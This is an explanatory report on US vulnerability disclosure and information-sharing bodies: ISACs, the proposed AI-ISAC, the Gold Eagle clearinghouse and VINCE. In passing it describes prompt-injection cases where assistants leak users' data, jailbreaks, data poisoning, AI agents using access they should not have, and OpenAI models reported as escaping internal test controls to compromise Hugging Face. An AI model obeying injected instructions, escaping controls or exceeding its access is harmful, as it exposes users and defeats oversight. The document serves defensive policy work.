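# AI cybersecurity information-sharing centres and voluntary vulnerability coordination between government and industry

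## What are sharing centres and coordinated disclosure, and how does AI change them?

In cybersecurity information sharing, companies, researchers and government agencies tell one another about weaknesses in software and attacks on it. In the United States, much of this sharing is voluntary, and it runs through two arrangements. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before the public learns of it, which happens after a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) are membership bodies, usually one per industry, that collect warnings about threats and pass them on. Both arrangements predate the AI systems that now find software flaws, contain flaws of their own and help attackers.

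The US government has responded with two new bodies, both based partly on the older arrangements. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the AI-ISAC, an ISAC for AI security threats. In July 2026 the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives vulnerability reports and sends them to those who can act on them.

### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Most vulnerabilities are undramatic, like a 2026 flaw in curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Users can store their server passwords in a file that curl reads. If a user gave curl a username without a password, and the file had no entry for that name, curl could use another user's password for the same server. Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research found the flaw, according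 to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926*, an entry in a public database of open-source flaws.

Rogers's report went to the maintainers who look after curl through HackerOne, a website where software makers receive such reports in confidence. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had described what happens next in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Only the reporter and the security team, then seven experienced maintainers, can see the report. The team answers within an hour on average, and several members then test the claim, which takes hours to days. They dismiss most reports quickly and accept a small fraction as vulnerabilities. They agree on a severity with the reporter, which for the password flaw was "low", a grade curl keeps for problems that are hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited.

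An accepted vulnerability needs a name that everyone can use, or two companies may discuss the same flaw without knowing it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort, supplies a numbered identifier, such as CVE-2026-8926 for the password flaw. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish a short record for each. The curl project is theaut­hority for its own software. MITRE, a US non-profit, is one of the bodies that assign numbers when no other authority will, but requesting a number from MITRE does not make it the coordinator of the repair.

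A CVE number is less conclusive than outsiders tend to assume. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 numbered flaws from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's official database. People can also disagree in good faith about whether a real bug deserves a number. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg describes a reporter who took a finding to MITRE after the curl team declined to number it, and the team stood by its decision.

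The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the official database, the National Vulnerability Database. NIST copies every CVE record into it and used to try to add details to each one, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, to help security staff decide what to repair first. In April 2026 it gave up that goal because submissions were growing faster than its staff could analyse them (NIST, 2026). It still prioritises some flaws, including those that attackers already exploit (The Hacker News, 2026). The rest stay in the database, but NIST no longer schedules them for prompt analysis.

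Meanwhile the maintainers write the repair, or patch. Stefan Eissing, another member of the curl team, fixed the password flaw. The team works more secretly on more severe flaws. In 2025 it put patches for low and medium flaws straight into curl's public code without mentioning that they concerned security, then explained them at the next release, which was never more than 56 days away. For high and critical flaws it still works in private and makes the code public no more than 48 hours before release. Up to seven days before release, it also alerts a closed mailing list of the groups that package curl into operating systems, so that they can prepare. During that week, those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret, which is called an embargo.

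A published fix doesn't protect people who still run the old version. The operators of the affected computers have to install it, which can happen much later, so many users can remain exposed for some time even if the maintainer does everything right. In autumn 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, the record for another curl flaw, listed the flaw as repaired in the development versions of Debian, a widely used operating system, but still open in two of its stable releases, bookworm and trixie.

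### Coordinated disclosure and CERT/CC

Instead of coordinating disclosure, a finder can publish at once or stay silent. Publishing at once warns users, but it also informs attackers when users can do little to protect themselves. Silence leaves users unaware of a danger that someone else may discover. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while a vulnerability is being repaired. Those involved keep asking what they should do with what they know, who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing more to do and nobody else needs to know.

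Often a finder and a maintainer handle this themselves. They may need a third party, called a coordinator, when the software's maker does not reply or disputes the report. Coordinators are also commonly needed when many products contain the same faulty component, because dozens of companies must then prepare patches and publish together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this work since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its staff check reports, trace the affected makers, help develop workarounds and publish advisories. They also built VINCE, a web platform where the parties to a case can confer.

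The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also coordinates disclosure, with a focus on systems such as power plants and medical devices. Neither body can order a company to repair anything under these programmes, but a coordinator can publish the flaw. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA may do so as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, even if there is no patch, when the maker is unresponsive or will not set a reasonable timetable. Finders have reason to be cautious about reporting flaws to a government, since intelligence agencies sometimes keep them secret for their own use. CISA therefore exempts vulnerabilities reported through the programme from the process in which US agencies decide whether to disclose or withhold a flaw.

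The embargo is the weak point of coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC warns that each added party and each added week makes a leak more likely, yet complicated repairs need more parties and more time. An embargo also assumes that nobody else will find the flaw before it is published. Once there is evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw, the usual advice is to publish earlier than planned.

### Information sharing and analysis centres

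An ISAC handles a continuous stream of warnings for a whole industry, whereas coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time. The model comes from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton signed on 22 May 1998 to protect critical infrastructure such as power, banking and telecommunications. The Clinton administration's white paper on the directive envisaged a single centre that would gather and analyse information from private companies, then pass it to industry and to a threat centre at the FBI. But the government instead asked each infrastructure sector to establish its own organisation, and the first ones formed in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The centres set up the council in 2003 to work with one another, and it now has 28 member organisations.

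Most ISACs are non-profits founded and governed by infrastructure owners and operators. Entry rules vary. The aviation centre is open to trusted private aviation companies worldwide, while the National Council of ISACs describes the communications centre as a joint partnership of industry and government. Members report signs of attack on their networks. The centre's analysts compare these reports, add material from government and other ISACs, and send warnings back to members. Most centres do this around the clock. Many also hold exercises and meetings, where security staff from competing firms get to know one another.

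That acquaintance matters because a company that reports an attack is admitting to its rivals that it was attacked. Rules on onward sharing lower the risk. The operating rules of FS-ISAC, the financial industry's centre, include the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that senders use to specify how widely a message may be shared. Recipients may not share a message marked red with anyone outside the original audience. The council, which is the centres' own association, says many ISACs share usable information faster than government does, but it gives no measurements.

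### Indicators, vulnerabilities and incidents

Sharing bodies handle at least three kinds of information, which are often grouped together as "threat information". Suppose an intruder uses a flaw in a bank's file-transfer software to steal customer records. The flaw is a vulnerability. The internet address from which the intruder connected is a threat indicator, which other companies can use to recognise the same attacker. The bank's account of the theft, including the dates, the systems involved and the losses, is an incident report.

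The three kinds of information need different handling. An indicator is most useful if it reaches as many companies as possible within hours, because the attacker can soon switch to another address. Computers can exchange indicators automatically, and a US law, the 2015 Sharing Act, protects companies that share them. An unpatched vulnerability needs to reach the few people who can write the patch. Circulating it widely and early is dangerous, because anyone who learns of it can try to build an exploit. An incident report does the most harm to the organisation that wrote it, which may face lawsuits or lose customers, but only it records what an attack did and which defences failed.

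A body can therefore be good at distributing one kind of information and badly suited to another. It is sensible to post a hostile internet address to an ISAC with hundreds of members, but risky to post an unpatched flaw there. Vulnerabilities go mainly through maintainers, coordinators and the CVE Program, while indicators go mainly to ISACs and CISA. Victims may tell the same organisations about incidents, but they also deal with regulators and the police, sometimes because the law requires it.

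### Where AI comes in

AI enters this picture in three separate ways, and proposals for new institutions do not always keep them apart.

A flaw that an AI system finds in ordinary software is an ordinary vulnerability. If an AI model had found curl's password bug, the same maintainers would have had to confirm and fix it, and the same operators would have had to install the new version. Such flaws go through coordinated disclosure, which involves maintainers, CERT/CC, CISA, the CVE Program and now Gold Eagle. AI changes how many reports arrive and how quickly.

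An AI flaw is a weakness in an AI model or in a system built on one. In a typical case, an AI assistant obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page and hands over its user's private messages. The developer of the model or of the product around it then has to act. CISA's disclosure programme covers AI, and its legal definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include such a case, since it covers "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. In practice, however, the cause may lie in how the model learned to respond rather than in a line of code, so there may be no patch to distribute and no clear way to confirm a repair.

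Attacks carried out with or by AI produce indicators and incident reports, which ISACs exist to share. A criminal may use a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, or an AI agent may break into a network with little human direction. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, therefore concluded that the United States does not need a separate AI-ISAC. It argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that existing centres already discuss it with their members. This argument is strong when AI merely speeds up a familiar attack, because the victim sees much the same traces as before. It is weaker when an AI developer holds the best evidence, because the developer's records may show how an attacker used its model against targets in several industries at once.

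An event can fall under more than one of these cases. For example, an attacker might use AI to find a vulnerability in the software that runs somebody else's AI agent. The victim would have information for the software's maintainers, the agent's developer and an ISAC.

### Arrangements built for human speed

In September 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from statistics in its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The older arrangements assume a slower pace at nearly every step. Finding a serious flaw used to take rare skill and long effort, so a few volunteers could check the reports that came in. Now one person with a capable model can produce reports faster than a team of seven can read them. Invented flaws are only part of the burden, and at curl that part is shrinking.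 By autumn 2026 its maintainers found that nearly all AI-written reports described something real, so they could not simply discard such reports.

Embargoes also protect less if many people search the same code with similar models, because two of them are more likely to find the same flaw within weeks of each other. A published patch has always shown attackers where the flaw was, but they needed time to work out an exploit, and operators used that time to install the patch. AI shortens the attackers' work more easily than the operators', because operators still have to test the patch and schedule downtime.

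Institutions have begun to adjust. In August 2026 NIST asked for advice on modernising its database, and Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the CVE system. Since 26 October 2026, the curl team has asked finders to report low and medium flaws in public from the start, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. It keeps secrecy for the small minority of flaws that it rates high or critical. The maintainers accept that public reporting gives attackers a somewhat longer opening, but they judged that they could no longer handle the reports any other way.

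## How would an AI information-sharing centre work?

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but does not appear to have launched it by early December 2026. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would set up the centre with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre would spread "AI-security threat information and intelligence" among critical infrastructure sectors, according to the passage of the plan that Cybersecurity Dive quoted in February 2026. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

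The plan left open who could join the centre, who would pay for it, and whether the government would run it or only help to start it. Some of the plan's other recommendations don't require a new centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it called on DHS to publish guidance for companies on fixing flaws in AI systems, and on federal agencies to prioritise sharing what they know about such flaws with the private sector.

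### What has happened since

Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the fullest official account at an industry meeting in Washington on 3 February 2026. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was moving through government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials wanted to balance government and industry leadership, avoid duplicating what companies already had, and design the centre well enough that the industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". A private body called AI-ISAC launched in October 2025, but it is not the centre that the Action Plan proposed.

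No official update seems to have followed Andersen's remarks. In July 2026, CyberScoop's report of them was still the newest story on its page about the AI-ISAC.

The government has meanwhile created other bodies that do parts of the same job. In July, CISA established ANCHOR-CI, a framework for meetings between government and infrastructure operators (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026). The same month, the White House announced Gold Eagle, which brings AI developers and providers of essential services together to share vulnerabilities that advanced AI finds (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

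In October, President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in it. A month later, the agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller, for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency's absence matters for the AI-ISAC because the Action Plan put CISA's parent department, DHS, in charge of the centre.

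On 12 November, members of the task force discussed the same problem of how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without worrying about legal consequences. They adopted no rule, according to Reuters reporting carried in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 8 December, Geller reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026) that the White House was also pressing regulators to increase voluntary sharing, out of concern that the government knows too little about mounting threats.

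### Who would join, and what would they share?

Most ISACs have a fairly clear membership, since banks belong in the financial centre and airlines in the aviation centre. An AI centre has no such obvious boundary. It could admit only the companies that develop the most capable models, or also the firms that build products on those models, or even the hospitals and power companies that use the products. A small group of developers could exchange sensitive details about how to break a model. A centre with thousands of members could warn more potential victims, but members would be reluctant to share a working attack with so many others.

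AI developers also have no obvious place in the existing system, because AI is not one of the government's critical infrastructure sectors. That may change. In August 2026 CyberScoop described a proposal that would let CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told the site he expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators, to become critical infrastructure eventually.

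The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has the most concrete answer on what to share. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, under which members exchange three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, along with the people and methods behind those attempts. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or operate on its own.

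Ordinary ISACs have no real equivalent of a capability of concern. A developer learns that a model can do something dangerous, and that a rival's next model may be able to do it too, even though there has been no attack or product malfunction. An AI-ISAC would probably have a narrower focus. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help agencies warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, malware that acts autonomously and vulnerabilities in AI models. If the government confined the centre to those subjects, developers would need somewhere else to discuss capabilities.

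### What would happen to a report?

The most detailed published procedure is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, issued in January 2025, six months before the Action Plan. It is for companies that work with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA created in 2021. The JCDC joins companies, other agencies and foreign governments in planning for and responding to attacks. Sharing is voluntary, and companies outside the JCDC can also send reports.

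Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on another company's AI model. A customer uploads a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and reveals other customers' details. If the bank follows CISA's checklist, it first states whether this was an incident, an attempted attack or suspicious activity, whether it observed the events itself or heard about them from another organisation, and how confident it is. Then it explains how the attacker got in and how the bank noticed, with times, internet addresses and any other technical traces. It also lists known vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and any others it considers critical even without evidence of exploitation.

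The bank then adds details that an ordinary incident report would lack. It gives the model's name, version, architecture and developer, and describes the other software and platforms connected to it. It estimates how many users the incident affected, what information they lost and which outside systems the model could access. An attacker could do more harm, for example, with an assistant that can move money than with one that only answers questions. The bank also reports effects on its own business, its suppliers and other infrastructure, and what it has done to limit the damage, such as going back to an earlier version of the model.

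If the bank has any idea who was responsible, it gives its evidence and its level of confidence. It describes the attacker's techniques, if possible using the terms in MITRE's public catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS. ATT&CK covers cyberattacks in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Last, the bank includes the malicious prompt and the assistant's response, so that others can see how the attack worked.

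Few victims could fill in all of this. The bank may not know the model's architecture, and the developer may not know which of the bank's systems the assistant could reach. CISA therefore accepts incomplete reports, and a centre that included both companies could combine their information.

The malicious prompt is harder to handle because it documents what happened at the bank but might also work against every other product built on the same model. CISA asks anyone with a non-public proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that an attack works, to send it through a separate vulnerability-disclosure form because it is too sensitive for ordinary sharing. That rule suits conventional software, where an exploit is usually easy to tell apart from the record of an incident, but a malicious prompt can be both. An AI-ISAC would need to decide whether the developer should see such a prompt before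 the other members do.

CISA combines the report with other information, checks and analyses it, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then share the result with companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners, as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. It can also alert other victims, share ways to detect the attack, work with others against the attacker's infrastructure or offer its services, and it often does several of these at once.

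Removing a company's name gives a bank reasonable cover, because there are thousands of banks, but it may protect a frontier AI developer less. There are only a few such developers, and a description of a model's architecture or an unusual safeguard could identify one of them even without a name. A centre could reduce this risk by publishing only the general pattern of an attack, but other developers would then have less to test their own models against.

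The playbook deliberately excludes fairness, ethics and AI safety, which CISA describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It would not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without an attacker's involvement. The 2015 Sharing Act protects only threat indicators and defensive measures, a narrower range of information than the checklist covers, so a company cannot assume that the law protects everything in its report.

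It is unclear whether companies still use the playbook. The JCDC, the unit responsible for it, lost much of its support staff when a contract expired in July 2025. The number of contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped the unit's small federal staff deal with more than 100 other agencies. CISA said at the time that it was taking steps to avoid disruption, and by February 2026 it was hiring again. But a company that sends in the checklist's nine sections of technical detail needs some assurance that a qualified person will read them.

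### Who would analyse reports, pay the bills and be in charge?

Any new centre would also face the JCDC's staffing trouble, since AI expertise is scarce and expensive. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" even to help policymakers understand how threats were changing, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A centre could temporarily borrow analysts from AI companies. They would understand the models, but they would be reading confidential reports about their employers' competitors.

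Who pays for a centre can affect who is able to use it, as the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) shows. It serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and for years federal money let them use it without paying for membership. In 2025 CISA confirmed that it was ending its support, according to StateScoop's *CISA ending MS-ISAC support*, and the centre turned to membership fees. Fees are hardest on the members who most need help, because a town that cannot afford a security team may also be unable to afford the fee. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

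In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI. State and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to look for vulnerabilities and decide which to repair first. This may help short-staffed governments, but an AI-ISAC would have reason to be careful about similar arrangements, because it might have to warn its members about a model made by a developer it depended on for money or tools.

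Federal funding would let an AI-ISAC admit small hospitals and water companies, but a single budget decision could exclude them again. Fees from large technology companies would be harder for a government to cut off, but might give those companies too much influence. A mixture seems safest, with developers paying most of the cost and no single funder able to shut the centre down.

The remaining choice is whether the government should be part of the centre. The Action Plan put DHS in the lead, whereas infrastructure companies founded and govern most existing ISACs. A government body can hold classified intelligence and more easily alert federal agencies. But companies may hesitate to report a flaw to a government that could then act against them.

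That worry grew in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards (Hersman 2026). Anthropic objected that the cause was a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher and former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, concludes that trust between the government and frontier developers is running low. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model now has an obvious reason to hesitate to report it to a federal centre.

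### Rival designs

The Frontier Model Forum, whose regular information exchange excludes the government, is the only one of the new AI arrangements described here with a record of use. By February 2026 its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also drawn on what they learned to develop guidance on prompts that could be used for either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum says sharing has helped members make their models safer, but it gives no figures for how much they shared or how many attacks they prevented. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers.

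The Forum's members can speak freely partly because sharing information is not the same as filing a formal report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop, distinguished the continuous exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from the formal notice that a company sends to an authority after an incident. It warned governments against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, since a company might then keep an early suspicion to itself until its lawyers had reviewed it. The drawback of this informal arrangement is that a hospital or power company outside the Forum cannot count on hearing about a jailbreak that affects its own AI products.

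The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would involve a much wider group. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance, more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for the exchange on 4 August 2026. Under the draft, organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify anyone affected, and study the causes together without assigning blame. They would examine the whole system around a model, including its tools, its monitoring and the people operating it. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. It would be governed independently so that no single vendor could control the findings.

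The emphasis on near misses is SAFE's most useful idea. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that if an AI agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number. If the agent tries and fails to get past a boundary, outsiders will usually never hear about it, although another company's agent may succeed with the same approach. SAFE was still only a proposal in August, and its backers were asking for public comments on how it should work. The draft depends on companies volunteering embarrassing information about events that nobody else noticed. Confidentiality makes sharing that information less damaging, but gives companies little reason to share it.

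Hersman's proposed AI threat fusion centre would handle secrets that neither the Forum nor SAFE could. Companies would tell intelligence agencies about suspicious users, dangerous prompts and worrying results from model tests, and the agencies would tell companies what hostile states and groups were trying to do. The centre would also run classified tests of frontier models. Hersman would start with biological risks, because few channels exist for sharing information about them and because a developer cannot judge which questions about a virus are suspicious without knowing what real weapons programmes are looking for.

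Much of the proposal aims to make this exchange acceptable to both sides. Companies would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The government could not use what companies shared for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and companies that took part in good faith would face less legal liability. The centre would not collect foreign intelligence itself. Companies and the government would share governance of the centre, and its oversight and legal powers would be modelled on those of the National Counterterrorism Center.

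Security clearances would limit how many people could take part, because they are slow to obtain and open only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many people from other countries. Hersman therefore suggests a small cleared core, one-time briefings for others and less secret versions of reports for more staff to read. Export-control law is another obstacle. A company could break it by sharing a finding related to weapons, so it may be legally safer at present to say nothing. Hersman thinks a formal centre would help by settling who may receive such findings, though some of the rules may need new legislation.

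*After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends giving the central role to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office would combine classified intelligence and information from industry, with help from CAISI, and send warnings to CISA and other agencies. This would be quicker to set up than a new centre, because the office already handles classified material. But it would place companies' information at the centre of the intelligence community, which might make companies that already distrust the government even more reluctant to contribute.

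Hersman does not expect allied countries to join a single international centre, because negotiating one would take too long. She instead suggests a network based on existing relationships, such as the one between CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The network could later take in more partners, for example through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, if they can deal with the export controls.

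### A new centre or the existing ones?

IT-ISAC makes the most direct case against a new centre. It argues that the government can already share intelligence about AI threats with existing ISACs, which have trusted procedures for handling sensitive material. The existing centres also know their industries. A hospital and a bank might receive the same AI-written phishing email, but they have different systems to protect and different reasons not to shut them down. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. Even so, a separate centre would add one more place for victims to report attacks and one more source of warnings for overworked security staff to compare.

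Events since the Action Plan have strengthened this argument. In July 2025, no federal body was devoted to vulnerabilities found by AI, but Gold Eagle now fills that role. The White House task force has subcommittees for working with infrastructure operators and for incidents. If the AI-ISAC opened in 2027 with the broad remit originally proposed, much of its work would overlap with theirs.

The best argument for a new centre is that it could share information about AI flaws and what developers know about attacks. Existing ISACs are organised by industry, but a single model may run in banks, hospitals and power companies at once. If someone finds a reliable way to make that model disobey its instructions, each industry's centre may see a few strange incidents, while the developer can see the common cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal security test and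 compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did inside its network, but OpenAI had the records of the models responsible. An organisation that regularly dealt with both kinds of company would be well placed to connect such evidence.

Existing centres have not yet filled this gap. Denise Anderson, chair of the National Council of ISACs, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* that the council was considering a working group on AI across all sectors. But the group's purpose would be to exchange advice on using AI responsibly, not to investigate attacks on AI systems.

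A small team of analysts could do this work without a large new membership body. The team could receive reports from developers, work out which industries are at risk and send warnings through those industries' existing ISACs. It would need the developers' confidence and a way to receive information that the Forum's members now share only with one another. Hospitals and banks could stay in their current centres, and classified intelligence about weapons could go through a separate channel like Hersman's. This would be less ambitious than the AI-ISAC in the Action Plan, but it would concentrate scarce analysts on the evidence that existing centres are least likely to see.

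## How does the US clearinghouse Gold Eagle work?

Unlike the AI-ISAC, Gold Eagle has been set up. President Trump ordered its creation in one paragraph of Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced the launch six weeks later. It deals with vulnerabilities in ordinary software, mainly those that AI models find. Taking part is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix a vulnerability.

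The government has explained little about how Gold Eagle works. The most useful description is a short fact sheet that CISA released on 14 August, but staff at Carnegie Mellon University, which helped build Gold Eagle, have described the system differently.

### The three tasks in the executive order

Section 2(d) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, as well as CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and their repair, and would also find and confirm vulnerabilities itself.

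Coordinating the search means deconfliction, or arranging who scans what. Ten companies might each pay to run an AI model on the same popular encryption library while nobody examines the software in hospital scanners. A clearinghouse could suggest that some of them look elsewhere, but only if they share their plans with it. Katie Moussouris, who co-authored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that other researchers will keep scanning whatever they want. She expects participants to save modestly on computing costs. She told Cybersecurity Dive for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that a more realistic goal would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

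The second task is finding vulnerabilities, so the clearinghouse would do its own searching as well as receive other people's reports. A senior White House official told reporters that it would use commercial AI models for the search, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Repair is the broadest task, running from deciding which flaws matter most to getting patches onto the affected computers. Trump gave the clearinghouse no new power to do any of this. His order relies on money Congress has already made available, and the White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle would use the government's "existing authorities and resources".

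### From the launch to the fact sheet

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline in the order. It said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities from several industries. On a press call that day, a senior official said engineers from industry and government were working together to sort, rank and fix them. The administrators were still creating a way to tell affected organisations about vulnerabilities without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

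A month later, CISA's fact sheet described Gold Eagle more narrowly, as "a software capability" for taking in AI-enabled vulnerability reports, validating them and removing duplicates. That covers part of the second task but leaves out coordinating scanning and distributing patches. The government hasn't abandoned either; *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, still lists both among Gold Eagle's intended functions.

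Officials use "Gold Eagle" to mean either the whole partnership between agencies and companies or the software that sorts incoming reports. This ambiguity probably explains some of the conflicting accounts of how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE, the web platform that CERT/CC built for handling disclosure cases.

### Are Gold Eagle and VINCE the same thing?

Accounts differ on how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive's launch report called VINCE the core of Gold Eagle and said that anyone could use it to report a vulnerability to the programme. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* placed Gold Eagle inside VINCE. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, described two platforms, with Gold Eagle collecting AI-generated reports and sending selected ones to VINCE. The Record and CyberScoop used a third name, "VINTS".

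"VINTS" is almost certainly VINCE. Both outlets gave its full name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which matches the title of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) documentation for VINCE, *Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)*. The two names sound similar, and the reporters were listening to a press call. CyberScoop called the platform new, but CERT/CC has used VINCE since 2020.

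CISA's fact sheet supports the account that Gold Eagle and VINCE are separate platforms. Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle does the first sorting, and that reports meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE. CISA also told people with a traditional report to keep using VINCE, and called Gold Eagle an "additional source" of reports, which suggests that it is not VINCE itself.

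The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the part of Carnegie Mellon that includes CERT/CC, gave a different account. Paul Ruggiero, a senior editor there, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in reports on the scale that AI produces, then use AI to analyse and rank them before passing them to CERT/CC. The two accounts may differ only in what they call VINCE. According to The Record, SEI also helped the government build the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, and its staff may use "VINCE" for the whole system. The conflict is not fully settled, but CISA's account is the better guide because it is more specific about where the handover happens and CISA helps to run Gold Eagle.

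CISA has since changed the platform for its own cases. A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* gave 17 September 2026 as the launch date for CISA's new platform, VINCE-NT. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a vulnerability has to report it through VINCE-NT, where CISA manages all its disclosure cases. Finders can still contact CERT/CC through the older VINCE, and CERT/CC may help them, but they shouldn't expect CISA to take a case reported there.

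Gold Eagle does not appear in the notice. If CISA now handles all its cases in VINCE-NT, its Gold Eagle reports presumably go there too, while those for CERT/CC could still go to the older platform. The two organisations would then need a reliable way to compare cases. Otherwise, both might contact the same maintainer about the same flaw, the kind of duplication Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

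### One report, from finder to hospital

Suppose hospitals open X-ray images with a free software library that two volunteers maintain. A security company's AI model finds that a deliberately damaged image can make the library run an attacker's commands. An attacker who gets such an image into a hospital's archive could take control of the server that stores it. No real flaw of this kind has been publicly linked to Gold Eagle, but the example shows what each step would involve.

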